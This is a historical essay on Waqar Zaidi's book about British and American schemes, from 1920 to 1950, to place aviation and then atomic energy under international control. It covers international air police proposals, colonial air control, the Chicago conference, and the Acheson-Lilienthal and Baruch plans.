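# Waqar Zaidi's Technological Internationalism and World Order (2021): from aviation schemes to atomic energy control

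## The book and its idea of technological internationalism

*Technological Internationalism and World Order*, by Waqar H. Zaidi, is a history of British and American proposals to transfer control of aviation, and later atomic energy, from individual states to international organizations. It covers 1920 to 1950. Cambridge University Press published it in 2021. Zaidi was then an associate professor of history at the Lahore University of Management Sciences. He had begun the work as a doctoral thesis at Imperial College London under David Edgerton, a historian of British technology and war. He used government archives in both countries, the private papers of campaigners, and the records of lobby groups and of the American atomic scientists. He also used newspapers, textbooks, comics and other material the public read.

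The proposals developed alongside the first two world organizations. The victors of the First World War set up the League of Nations, which began work in 1920, to settle disputes between states and deter aggression. The United States never joined it. The United Nations replaced the League after 1945. Both organizations depended on collective security, in which member states act together against any state that attacks another. The term "liberal internationalism" refers both to the movement behind these organizations and to its belief that cooperation, law and organization among states can replace war.

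Some internationalists wanted to give these organizations machines as well as treaties. Under the boldest plans, the League would have had its own bombers and airliners, and in 1946 the American government presented the Baruch Plan for the control of atomic energy to the United Nations. Zaidi argues that one ideology lay behind all of these schemes. He calls it technological internationalism, and says it combined liberal internationalism with a belief that modern machines and technical experts could bring world peace and keep it. The label is his own, since the people he describes mostly spoke of "machines", "inventions" or "science", and "technology" became the usual word only in the mid-1940s. His main historical claim is that the aeroplane and the bombing raid laid the foundation for how internationalists responded to the atomic bomb.

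Zaidi has two complaints about earlier histories. One is that they stop at the Second World War. Historians have generally attributed the campaign for international control of atomic energy to the scientists and the shock of the bomb. That account starts in August 1945 and leaves out the interwar plans for aircraft. His other complaint is that earlier histories mostly overlook internationalists' support for military force. Martin Ceadel, for instance, classed the League of Nations Union, the main British society supporting the League, as part of the peace movement, and treated militarists as that movement's opponents. This division leaves little room for people who wanted the League to bomb aggressors. Zaidi does credit Edgerton, Mark Mazower and Michael Pugh with having explored the military side already.

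Technological internationalists shared an ideology but not a single programme. In lectures at Princeton in 1963, David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, confessed that he and others had been under the spell of a "Grand Solution" to the atom. Zaidi thinks that Lilienthal remembered the proposals as more uniform than they had been. The proposals did share a line of reasoning, which held that inventions tie nations together and also make war far more destructive. Governments and diplomats had caught up with neither change, so an international organization with an expert staff had to do it for them. To be obeyed, the organization would need the most modern weapons, which it would use as a police force would. Zaidi's first chapter, *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag*, covers most of this reasoning in a survey of British and American writing on international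 relations from 1910 to 1950. Different writers relied on different steps of the argument, some of which are sounder than others.

### Interdependence

The oldest step is interdependence, the condition in which trade, transport and communication make nations rely on one another. Followers of the Victorian free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden had long set industry and commerce against militarism. Norman Angell, a widely read British writer on world affairs, kept this contrast but made machinery central to it. In *The Great Illusion* and *Arms and Industry* (1914), he argued that war had become irrational because nations had divided labour among themselves, and cheaper transport and better communication had made them depend on one another. *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag* shows that Angell credited this change to a few recent inventions, such as the steam engine, the railway and the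 telegraph, rather than to the slow improvement of travel over centuries.

In *Public International Unions* (1911), the American diplomat and political scientist Paul Reinsch argued that internationalism was arriving through necessity, whether or not people supported it as an ideal. Letters and telegrams crossed borders, so states had already had to create the Universal Postal Union and the Telegraphic Union. Leonard Woolf made much the same case for British readers in *International Government* (1916). Both men favoured many small specialist bodies, whereas the economist J. A. Hobson wanted a single large one. In 1924 Philip Noel-Baker, the first holder of a chair of international relations at the University of London, updated the argument. He wrote that aircraft and wireless were renewing the work of integration begun by the steamship, the railway and the telegraph, and that the League's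 Covenant was the political instrument the new conditions required. By 1932 the Liberal intellectual Ramsay Muir could open a book on interdependence by calling the idea a platitude.

The weakest step in this reasoning is to treat contact as agreement. Two countries that trade coal for grain need each other, but they may still want different prices, borders and allies, and the country that can do without the trade for longer has leverage over the other. Angell's argument, if correct, shows that war is unprofitable, but not that governments will stop fighting, still less that they will come to want the same things. Muir saw some of this difficulty and devoted a chapter to the "Perils of Interdependence" that arise when nations grow closer but remain nationalist.

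Opponents pressed the point harder. John Bassett Moore, an American authority on international law, observed in 1933 that the French and the Germans had lived side by side for centuries and needed no device to bring them into contact. Moore wanted to keep the United States out of European quarrels, but his example is still a good one. In Britain, E. H. Carr wrote in 1939 that the mass media were not inherently internationalist and served whoever controlled them. The fullest reply that Zaidi reports in *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag* came from Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the "realist" school, which explains world politics by the pursuit of power. Morgenthau argued in 1946 that modern communications had strengthened existing political unity within countries but had not created any. He saw no reason why a technologically united world should become politically united.

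Internationalists had begun to drop the argument from interdependence by then. At an American conference in 1943 on the future United Nations, Quincy Wright, a scholar of international law at Chicago, was the only speaker to justify the new organization by interdependence. Others preferred the language of the Atlantic Charter, the Anglo-American statement of war aims of 1941. Frederick Schuman's *International Politics* was the most widely read American textbook on the subject in the 1930s, but its 1948 edition barely mentioned interdependence. The hopeful strand of internationalism was weakening as the fearful strand grew, which matters for any claim that a single ideology ran from 1920 to 1950.

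### Scientific war

The frightened strand began with the First World War. David Davies, a Welsh industrialist and Liberal MP, set it out at length in *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930), where he named aeroplanes and poison gas as the most powerful of the new weapons. He thought states still fought because of nationalism, imperialism and the lack of any authority above them, and that the new weapons only made the result deadlier. James Shotwell, a historian and leading American internationalist, argued in 1929 that war in a "scientific era" draws in the entire economy of each side, and in 1936 he warned of a return to the Dark Ages.

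Wright gave the idea its most elaborate form in *A Study of War* (1942), the 1,500-page product of a research project he had led since 1926. He argued that arms races alternate between periods when defence has the advantage and periods when attack does, and that attack had had the advantage since 1914. In his view, this favoured aggressive totalitarian states, which were better at mobilising a whole society for war, and pushed democracies to copy some of their traits. Wright also held that interdependence makes modern wars spread. *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag* thus contains two claims from the same circle of writers, that closer connection brings peace and that it spreads war. Both can be true, but if they are, connection alone does not determine whether there is peace or war.

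Politicians outside the movement shared the fear. Stanley Baldwin, the leader of the British Conservatives, warned in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". According to *World police for world peace* (2009), he reasoned that the sky was too vast for fighters to have a good chance of intercepting a raid, so the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. He spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

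This step assumes that attack will keep its advantage over defence. Internationalists also assumed that new weapons come out of civilian science. If they do, a treaty that bans the weapons leaves their source untouched, so safety also requires supervising laboratories, factories and airlines.

### Cultural lag

Internationalists used the idea of cultural lag to explain why a world so closely connected, and so frightened of war, still had so little international government. According to this idea, social and political institutions fall behind technical change, and the gap causes conflict. The American sociologist William Ogburn named it; he published his theory in *Social Change* (1922) and later recalled having first used the term in 1914. Ogburn wrote about national societies, but *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag* traces similar arguments about international relations to Britain,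 where Angell used one in 1913 and the classicist Alfred Zimmern another in 1914, so internationalists did not need to get the idea from Ogburn. By the 1920s nearly all of them were using it.

They used it in several forms. Some said that weapons had outrun society's power to control them, and others that the nation-state could not cope with the effects of modern transport. In a third version, popular in America, the problem was the backwardness of the social sciences. Raymond Fosdick put this version in the title of his lectures, *The Old Savage in the New Civilization* (1928), and called for the study of mankind to adopt the methods of physics and chemistry. He expected such study to confirm the need for a League. A British pamphlet on the air menace, *Frankenstein and his Monster*, has a cruder version. It blames the lack of international control rather than the airman, the scientist or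 the politician, with mankind as Frankenstein and the science of aviation as the monster.

The idea of a lag was attractive because its supporters could treat the objection that states were becoming more nationalist as a description of the lag itself. But an argument that can absorb every objection this way is hard to test. A new international agency counts as evidence of where history is going, and a new war as evidence that institutions have not caught up. The metaphor also assumes a destination, since something can lag only if it ought to be further along. Those who diagnosed the lag often proposed remedies as well. Fosdick wanted more social science, and John Herman Randall, who founded a body called the World Unity Foundation, wanted rulers to look to "social engineers and technicians" for guidance.

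By 1945 sociologists had produced enough criticism of Ogburn for Joseph Schneider to review it in an article, "Cultural Lag: What Is It?". Ogburn's own later work fits poorly with how internationalists used his ideas. In *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), a study that United Airlines paid for, he concluded that the effect of flying depends on the country. Civil aviation would encourage internationalism in a small and cohesive state, but in a large one with several languages and poor communications it would strengthen nationalism by binding the nation together. Military aviation would strengthen nationalism in any case. He still expected regional groupings and, in time, cooperation in world government. The atomic bomb brought the theory of cultural lag a final period of attention. Hornell Hart, a sociologist at Duke University, drew graphs to show that the social sciences could catch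 up with physics, but *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag* reports that the theory faded from work on international relations soon afterwards.

### Rule by experts

If old-fashioned politicians are the ones who lag, it seems sensible to bypass them. The British political scientist H. R. G. Greaves believed that the League of Nations had started to do this. In *The League Committees and World Order* (1931), he argued that its best contribution to peace was "technical and administrative". He thought its committees succeeded because experts sat on them and kept to technical questions, and that each success built a habit of cooperation. He expected such work to make national governments unnecessary in time. H. G. Wells went further in his novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), in which a small group of airmen ends up running the world.

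Greaves assumed that technical questions can be separated from political ones, and that trust gained in technical work will carry over to politics. Woolf, who was on his side, reviewed Greaves's book the year it came out and found it too optimistic about what some of the committees had done. Zimmern had once shared the faith in League experts. People in Geneva had imagined that high politics would gradually shrink as one issue after another passed to specialists, but in 1936 he judged their hopes "unfounded".

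The idea survived the failure of the League. David Mitrany, in *A Working Peace System* (1943), proposed separate international bodies for railways, shipping, aviation and broadcasting, each with only the powers its task required, and expected the growing network of these bodies to lead to political union. His "functional" approach became fashionable in universities and governments. According to *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag*, it lost ground in the early 1950s, when even supposedly technical agencies such as UNESCO were caught up in political disputes. Questions seem to stay technical as long as no government cares very much about the answers, which is true of postage rates but not of bombers.

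### Force under the name of policing

Technological internationalism differs from pacifism because expert committees might run a postal union but could not stop an invasion. Zaidi applies Edgerton's term "liberal militarism" to its preference for defending liberal states with advanced weapons under civilian control instead of mass armies. This approach appealed because it would save soldiers' lives and protect democracy at home from militarism. The weapons were to be used against civilian as well as military targets.

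Davies proposed a mechanism he called the differentiation of weapons. States would keep their older, less effective arms and hand over the scientific ones to an international organization, so that no state could hope to fight it. In *Total Peace* (1943), Ely Culbertson, a celebrity bridge player, presented a similar division between heavy and light weapons to a large American audience, and he too based his proposed international police force on it.

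Internationalists used the word "police" to present an air raid authorized by an international body as law enforcement rather than war. They treated the world as a society under one law, in which a constable can knock down a burglar without being at war with him. Zaidi sees this as a way of managing the contradiction in using fearsome weapons to keep the peace. The analogy is poor because bombing a town, unlike arresting a suspect, mostly harms people who have broken no law. The suspects were also known in advance, since the new forms of collective security were meant to defend liberal states against the revisionist powers in the 1930s and against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. The summary of the third chapter of *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) dates the appearance of a "more muscular internationalism" to the mid-1930s, as the fascist threat grew, and ties British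 plans to national enthusiasm for aviation as much as to fear of bombing.

### The imperial precedent

People in the 1920s had reason to think aircraft could do police work, because Britain was already using them to police its empire. Early in 1920 eight aircraft helped to defeat Mohammed Abdullah Hassan, a leader who had troubled British Somaliland for some twenty years, in a campaign that cost £80,000. Putting down the Iraqi rebellion later that year cost £40 million. According to Corum's *Air Control*, the Royal Air Force was fighting to survive as a separate service, and it offered to hold Iraq for a fraction of the cost of an army garrison. It took command there in October 1922 with eight squadrons and four companies of armoured cars. *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992), MERIP's review of David Omissi's history of the subject, reports that British military spending in Iraq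 fell from over £20 million to less than £3.5 million in 1925.

Internationalists noticed the apparent success of aircraft in controlling vast territories cheaply. The summary of Zaidi's second chapter, *Controlling Scientific War* (2021), connects this apparent success with the belief that only aircraft could give an international organization the power to enforce its decisions. Zaidi writes that internationalists hoped to apply imperial lessons to the "metropolitan centres of civilization".

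The lessons of air control were worse than they looked. Corum shows that part of the saving came from replacing British troops with Indian army brigades, which the government of India paid for. Most sizeable operations needed soldiers on the ground. The air force bombed Sulaymaniyah, the base of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud, for months without noticeably affecting his followers' morale, and it took a combined campaign of three years to drive him out. In November 1928, aircraft dropped 182 bombs on India's North-West Frontier, and 102 of them missed the target villages altogether. Where bombing did work, the effect usually wore off within a year or so. Corum concludes that the government and the public accepted air control because it was cheap, despite its only modest success, and that the RAF's own favourable account became the one that people knew. Most internationalists probably knew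 that account too.

Satia (2014), in *Drones*, explains how officials came to regard bombing in peacetime as acceptable. The Air Ministry answered critics who called it inhumane by comparing it with naval bombardment and blockade, which are acts of war. When others called it inaccurate, an official replied that it was meant to work through terror, since villagers who believed that every aeroplane was watching them would behave. This terror depended on making an example of some villages. Arthur Harris, who would lead Bomber Command in the Second World War, reported from Iraq in 1924 that four or five machines could practically wipe out a village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people. Officials justified this to one another by saying that Arabs loved fighting, took bombs as acts of God and had no civilians in the European sense.

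These were arguments for treating Iraq differently from Europe, so they are an odd basis for an air police over Europe. T. E. Lawrence, who helped to devise air control, said at the start that it was "not capable of universal application". Some people proposed using it against strikers or the Irish, MERIP notes, but Britain never did. During the Arab revolt in Palestine of 1936 to 1939, Harris proposed dropping a 250- or 500-pound bomb on each village that "speaks out of turn", but the army turned him down. Palestine had more towns than Iraq and good communications with the outside world, as Corum points out, and people abroad would have heard if the RAF had destroyed the wrong village.

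## Plans to put aviation under international control, 1920–1945

Discussions before and during the Paris peace talks of 1919 about giving the League of Nations a military arm came to nothing. The League's Covenant provided for joint military action but left each member free to stay out, and the League never used the provision. Over the next 25 years, internationalists tried to make up for this weakness with aircraft.

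The historian Brett Holman's article *World police for world peace*, which is independent of Zaidi's work, describes an early proposal from 1922. Lord Robert Cecil, a Conservative who had helped to create the League, proposed that its members earmark large numbers of aeroplanes to crush anyone who launched a sudden air attack. Each country would keep its own aircraft and pilots and lend them when needed. P. R. C. Groves, who had recently retired as Britain's air representative at the League, called this the "most promising" suggestion any member had made.

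Interest in these plans grew after two attempts to strengthen the League's guarantees failed, the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance in 1923 and the Geneva Protocol in 1924. In 1927 Philip Noel-Baker proposed a version of Cecil's scheme with skeleton bases and depots that foreign air units could use when they came to help a threatened country. That year the psychologist William McDougall went much further and proposed that states disband their air forces and a small international one replace them, with the International Court directing it against anyone who broke the peace. He thought nobody would resist it because it would be the only air force in existence.

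Zaidi's chapter *Controlling Scientific War* explains why Noel-Baker and David Davies, who began by supporting disarmament, came to want an armed League. Because they thought of weapons as products of science, they came to see disarmament as technical work for experts in weapons or international relations. But experts could not do this work alone. Someone had to decide which aeroplanes counted as bombers, inspect the factories, and act if a government cheated, so Noel-Baker and Davies concluded that disarmament depended on a powerful international organization.

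Davies set conditions for an international police force in 1930. It had to be stronger than any possible enemy, including countries outside the League such as the United States and the Soviet Union. It could not interfere in members' domestic affairs, and it would protect only states that contributed to it. The League would command it. It would include land and sea forces as well as aircraft, so that no country had to give up a large navy while another kept a large army. Davies did not think aircraft were ready to do the job alone. In 1932 he founded the New Commonwealth Society to campaign for the force, and despite his caution its publications dealt almost entirely with aircraft.

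### The French proposals at Geneva

The most detailed official scheme came from France. The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932 with delegations from 59 countries. Three days later, before the general debate had begun, the French war minister, André Tardieu, proposed a plan. The French Delegation (1932) sorted aircraft by unladen weight and used letters for the limits, which experts were to replace with numbers.

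| Aircraft | Who would hold them | The League's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Military, above *y* tons | The League | Full control, including bases and command |
| Military, between *z* and *y* tons | States that promised to lend them | Permanent inspection, and use in common action against an aggressor |
| Military, up to *z* tons | States | None |
| Civil, above *x* tons | An international air service under the League | Requisition at any time |
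| Civil, up to *x* tons | National owners | None, but the machines had to be unfit for military use |

Under the French plan, states would permanently hand over their heaviest bombers to the League. They would lend it those in the middle weight group when it acted under Article 16 of the Covenant, which covered members that went to war in breach of their obligations. The French also wanted to ban bombing beyond a fixed distance from the front line, except against air bases and long-range guns, and to treat a flagrant breach of this ban as prima facie evidence of resort to war. A country bombed in this way could take back the aircraft it had promised to lend, as long as it notified the League.

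The French text dealt with airliners first, and the delegation called putting them under international control "the necessary condition" of the rest. It was concerned about convertibility, the ease with which a country could turn airliners into bombers. Groves had pointed out in 1922 that Britain's airlines were few and weak compared with those of the Continent. If every government scrapped its air force, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest bombing fleet. The French plan therefore reserved large civil aircraft for the League's service and required governments to promise not to seize them. To make this easier to accept, the plan divided orders among national aircraft industries and let states run routes to their colonies with aircraft the League had approved, at their own expense if the League asked. A conference study by the League of Nations (1932) concluded that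 international control would serve economic interests as well as security.

The middle group of aircraft was a weak point because it would stay on national airfields until the League called for it, and an aggressor could refuse to send its share. The League would then depend on its own heavy bombers and on whatever other members lent. There was also no agreed way to identify the aggressor. The French said the plan would be "unthinkable" without certain measures, including a definition of aggression, compulsory arbitration and guarantees of a rapid decision, but they left concrete proposals for later. Nothing would take effect until every party had ratified the final convention.

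The French may not have expected it to. Thomas Davies's *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (2004) quotes Louis Aubert, who helped devise the plan, admitting in private that common action against aggressors was "unreal" as an idea and "real as a tactic", since the conference was a kind of theatre for world opinion. France wanted Britain and the United States to make new promises of help against Germany. If they refused, a plan that made disarmament depend on those promises would put the blame on them. Joseph Paul-Boncour, who became war minister in June 1932, offered a more serious version that November. Continental armies would shrink to militias, and their offensive weapons would stay in their country of origin under an international commission. He persisted though his own generals opposed him, but Germany had already walked out of the conference, and the British and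 Americans barely saw what he was conceding.

### The British campaign

British campaigners had more ambitious ideas than the French government. Noel-Baker, who had served as assistant to the conference's president, published the most influential scheme in 1934. He proposed that the League recruit, equip and pay a single corps whose members would owe allegiance to the League alone. The chief of staff would come from a small country such as Sweden or the Netherlands, because no great power would trust a rival's officer. The bases would also be in smaller countries, where no powerful government could seize them. Noel-Baker thought 1,000 aircraft would be enough for Europe at first and would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European countries were spending on their air forces.

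Noel-Baker wanted the League's air force to have fighters and no bombers. He shared the common belief that fighters could not stop a bombing raid, but his scheme assumed that states would already have disbanded their air forces. The League's pilots would therefore face only converted airliners, which they could outfly, and they could also attack the airfields from which the raids came. If all this failed, he expected the League to mobilise the civil aircraft of other countries and bomb the aggressor's cities until the aggressor stopped. Thompson (2026), in *Disarmament, collective security and internationalism*, finds an apparent inconsistency here, and it is hard to disagree, since a force meant to spare civilians still relied, in the last resort, on bombing them.

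Other supporters disagreed about how much bombing to allow. Philip Mumford, a former RAF officer, wanted the air police to attack military targets but ruled out attacks on civilians. L. E. O. Charlton, a retired air commodore and socialist, ended a 1937 book with a fictional war in which an international force bombs Italy's ports and dams. In the story, Italian civilians panic and universal peace follows. Clement Attlee, then Labour's deputy leader, suggested in 1934 that the force could also take over colonial air policing.

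In 1935 Jonathan Griffin, a writer on air policy, summarised a committee's plan for civil flying. A corporation called World Airways would own every aircraft and aerodrome in the world, and would recruit no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. Post offices would sell its shares to the public. The corporation could not insure its property against war, so the committee hoped that ordinary shareholders would have a financial interest in preventing even distant wars. Two-thirds of the countries in the scheme, not counting any at war, could turn the fleet against an aggressor.

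The campaign had wide formal support. Labour's 1935 manifesto promised to propose the abolition of national air forces, international control of civil aviation and an international air police. The League of Nations Union had adopted a version of the police force proposal in November 1934. Clifford Allen, who founded the centrist Next Five Years Group, believed that aviation would "either destroy or save our civilization", a phrase Zaidi (2011) used in the title of an article on proposals for controlling aviation between 1920 and 1945. The New Commonwealth Society stayed small, with 1,772 members by 1936. Winston Churchill became its president that year, but the historian Michael Pugh, whom Thompson cites, sees little sign that he used the post for anything except calling for war preparations.

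### Opposition and failure in the 1930s

The Air Ministry, which ran the RAF, wanted Britain to keep a national force of heavy bombers to deter attack. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer and civil servant at the ministry, argued that no country would let the League decide between war and peace on its behalf. He had written in 1928 that an international air force could come only after the federation of Europe. His objection was better than most, because the campaigners never explained why governments that would not promise to fight for one another would give up their means of fighting.

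The Air League, a lobby for British air power, told MPs in 1932 that abolishing military aircraft and internationalizing civil ones would make it impossible to police the empire. It later argued that an air force could not stop an army from crossing a frontier, and that using one against an aggressor could ruin "a whole people". It also described bombing on the empire's frontiers as humane and effective. Philip Noel-Baker asked how the same bomber became the most hated means of war once the League of Nations wanted to use it.

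Some on the left also opposed the force. The pacifist Helena Swanwick thought that it would arrive too late to prevent a surprise attack and could then only devastate the attacker's country, and that the threat of it might push a government to strike first. Tom Wintringham, a communist journalist, said that people in Hampstead Garden Suburb, a comfortable part of London, naturally trusted in a kindly world police, but workers who had met the real police did not.

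Noel-Baker later called the campaign by "air interests" a principal factor in defeating air disarmament. Thompson finds the Air League's influence hard to measure, and the British government had its own reasons to refuse. In December 1931, before the conference opened, the Cabinet had decided against any security guarantees in Europe beyond those it had given at Locarno in 1925. France would not disarm without such guarantees, and a League force had no prospect of British support. Thomas Davies shows that the British ignored the Tardieu plan.

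Britain proposed a ban on bombing and told the conference in July 1932 that it would go to "any length", in agreement with other powers, to protect civilians, according to Hansard (1932). But it insisted on an exception for police bombing, which by one historian's account made it the laughing stock of Geneva. In February 1933 its delegate, Anthony Eden, argued that abolishing military aircraft required international control of civil ones. Press Association's *Regulation of Aviation* reported that the United States replied that its geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable. According to the press report *World Disarmament*, the British draft convention of that year left the abolition of military aircraft to a future commission and made it depend on effective supervision of civil aircraft. The possibility of converting civil aircraft to military use, which was the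 best argument for controlling all aviation, had become a reason to delay abolishing military aircraft alone.

By September 1933 France had dropped its demand to transfer weapons to an international force, in return for a four-year trial of arms inspections. Hitler took Germany out of the conference and the League in October, and the conference adjourned for good in June 1934. Charlton recognised in 1937 that Germany and Italy would never join an international air force, and calculated that it would need about 3,000 aircraft, a third more than the largest national air force had. The more governments rearmed, the larger the League's force had to be, and the less likely they were to pay for it. After the Munich agreement of 1938 Charlton stopped waiting for an international force and called for faster British rearmament. George Orwell made the same objection to H. G. Wells in 1941, writing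 that most sensible people agreed that the world should control the air, but that not one of the five great military powers would submit to it.

### A United Nations air force

The idea revived as the Allies began to win. Spaight, by then retired, called the bomber the "ideal weapon for smothering aggression" and hoped that the wartime alliance would stay armed and form the basis of a new international society. In *Air Power for a United Nations*, Zaidi (2021) describes the coalition behind a postwar force. In the United States, it combined supporters of international law and a strong United Nations with a lobby that wanted peacekeeping work for the enlarged aircraft industry. British supporters hoped to police the world jointly with the Americans and to gain influence over an integrated Europe. An air force run by the victors would have suited many of them, though it differed considerably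 from Noel-Baker's neutral corps under a Swede.

The revival also helps in judging the main disagreement between Holman and Zaidi, which is over why the international air force was popular. Both see it as a product of liberal internationalism, and both trace it through to the United Nations Charter. Holman argues that its popularity rose and fell with internationalism and with belief in the "knock-out blow", an air attack on cities so severe that a country would surrender within days or weeks. To that fear Zaidi (2021), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, adds national enthusiasm for aviation and pride in Britain's aerial and scientific strength. Holman's explanation fits the early 1930s better, when even Griffin defended his world airline as a way to avert a catastrophe that would destroy civilisation. By 1944 Allied bombers dominated the air over Europe, and Spaight changed his mind because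 of what they had done, which fits Zaidi's explanation better.

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted the plan for the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in 1944, and the San Francisco conference completed the Charter in 1945. Zaidi (2021), in *Technological Internationalism*, writes that the internationalists' proposals entered the Charter through Article 45. The Article's wording supports only part of this claim. It requires members to "hold immediately available national air-force contingents for combined international enforcement action". The Security Council sets the contingents' strength and readiness, with advice from a Military Staff Committee, but only within limits each member accepts in a special agreement under Article 43.

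National contingents differ from a supranational force in who owns the aircraft and whom the airmen obey. Under Noel-Baker's scheme, the League would have owned the aircraft and no government could have recalled the crews. Article 45 leaves the crews in their national air forces, and a government that objects to an operation can withhold them. Any permanent member of the Security Council can also veto the operation. The Article is therefore closer to Cecil's earmarked aeroplanes of 1922, or to the middle group of aircraft in the Tardieu plan, than to the air police that the New Commonwealth Society wanted. Even this weaker arrangement has never been used, because no member has concluded an agreement under Article 43. Holman blames the Cold War. He also observes that the Charter puts air power first among the Council's military options, and Article 42 does refer to "air, sea, or land forces".

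### Civil aviation and the Chicago conference

Planners dealt with airlines separately, and commercial interests were more obvious in these plans. Zaidi's (2021) chapter *Wings for Peace* takes its title from a Labour Party pamphlet on postwar flying. British proposals called for a powerful international organization to manage civil aviation. Their supporters believed that aircraft could bring the world together, but they also expected American airlines to expand worldwide after the war and wanted the organization to protect British airlines. Most American internationalists agreed with their government and aviation industry that aviation, as a global activity, needed as little regulation as possible. They called this freedom of the air, and it would have favoured the country with the most aircraft.

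A wartime pamphlet by the American Historical Association noted that almost every country planned to run airlines over other countries' territory, though many also hoped to restrict flights over their own. When delegates met in Chicago in November 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed a world air authority that would control the main international routes and own the aircraft flying them. The Southland Times' *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944), a New Zealand editorial, called the idea idealistic but admitted that it came from countries weak in air power, which had the most to gain from central control. Lord Swinton, for Britain, returned to the danger that civil aircraft could be converted to military use. According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Civil Aviation* (1944), he warned that a country with a large fleet of transport planes could launch airborne troops, as Germany had done in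 Holland in 1940.

The conference gave neither side what it wanted. The Chicago Convention of 7 December 1944 begins by recognising that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. It set up the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards but owns no airlines and allocates no routes. A separate agreement allowed its signatories' airlines to cross one another's territory and to land for fuel or repairs. Few countries accepted a broader American-backed agreement on the right to carry passengers and cargo, so governments negotiated that right in pairs, as Britain and the United States did at Bermuda in 1946. Only one sentence of the Convention, Article 4, deals with the danger that had led the French to demand control of every large airliner. It commits each state not to use civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with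 the Convention's aims.

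## From aircraft to the atomic bomb, 1945–1950

Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, six weeks before the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Few of those who had negotiated Article 45, on air contingents, knew about the bomb. After Hiroshima, internationalists moved much of their effort from aircraft to the international control of atomic energy. Full international control meant taking research, plants, raw materials and bombs away from states and giving them to the United Nations.

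Governments took up the idea quickly. According to teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared in November 1945 that there was no defence against the bomb and that only international control could save civilization. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946.

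### The competing schemes

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 and the Baruch Plan of that June are well-known documents from the American debate over atomic control. In his chapter *A Battle for Atomic Internationalism* (2021), Zaidi treats them as two of a larger set of competing proposals. Others came from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the United Nations Association, the World Federalists and the organized atomic scientists. Each group wanted the public and the government to adopt its own version of atomic control and the world order that went with it. Zaidi argues that rival proposals and their proponents' ideas about international relations and expertise shaped these schemes as much as the danger of the bomb did.

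Officials had rival ideas too, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace back to 1944 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a working paper written with AI governance in mind. That year the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating, but he did not explain how control would work. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, proposed moving in stages from shared science to United Nations inspection, after which the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department's version a month later allowed one stage to begin before the previous one had finished. Washington and Moscow would disagree about the order of the stages for years.

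The Carnegie Endowment's *Utilization and control of atomic energy* (1946) is a draft convention that the legal subcommittee of its atomic energy committee prepared in June 1946, in consultation with other legal, political and scientific experts. Scientists in Chicago had already drafted a convention. Nonpro Archive's *Page 35 from Truman. Papers of HST. Official File. OF 680* (2023) reports that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* compared it with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in April, and that both called for an international agency. Zaidi also records reactions to the Carnegie draft from David Lilienthal and from William Higinbotham of the Federation of American Scientists, which supports his point that the authors were watching one another.

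The contest was unequal, though, because only a government could make Moscow an offer. A private draft mattered if it changed what officials proposed, and that influence is much easier to show for the scientists than for the Endowment.

### How the official plans would have worked

Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson in January 1946, partly to keep atomic diplomacy within his department. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by Lilienthal, then head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power project. The board included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Atomic Archive's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) also lists the business leader Chester Barnard and Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto as members.

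The consultants believed that inspection alone would fail. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* quotes their view that work on atomic power and work on bombs were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A government could therefore do most of the work needed for a bomb while building power stations. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every dangerous activity, from mining onwards. States could still run power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or mixed with another isotope to make it useless in a bomb.

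Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose largely because Congress trusted him, refused to be a "messenger boy" for this report. He presented an altered version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko replied with a Soviet plan five days later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns what | The Authority owns all mines, refineries and dangerous plants; states may run power stations | The Authority owns or manages only activities "potentially dangerous to world security"; private firms mine and refine | States keep their materials and plants |
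| Who inspects | The Authority licenses and inspects civilian plants | The Authority, after an early survey of Soviet resources | A committee under the Security Council checks compliance |
| Who punishes violations | Left open | The United Nations, with no veto | Each state, under its own laws |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | In phases, once the Authority exists | Once the Authority can ensure that no other state can build one | Within three months of the treaty coming into force |

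The Acheson-Lilienthal Report deliberately said nothing about punishment. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, this was to avoid terms that suggested distrust of the Soviet Union. The report instead proposed, as a precaution, that the Authority spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would gain a decisive lead if the system broke down and governments seized whatever was on their soil. It also left open whether the United Nations would destroy the American bombs or keep them.

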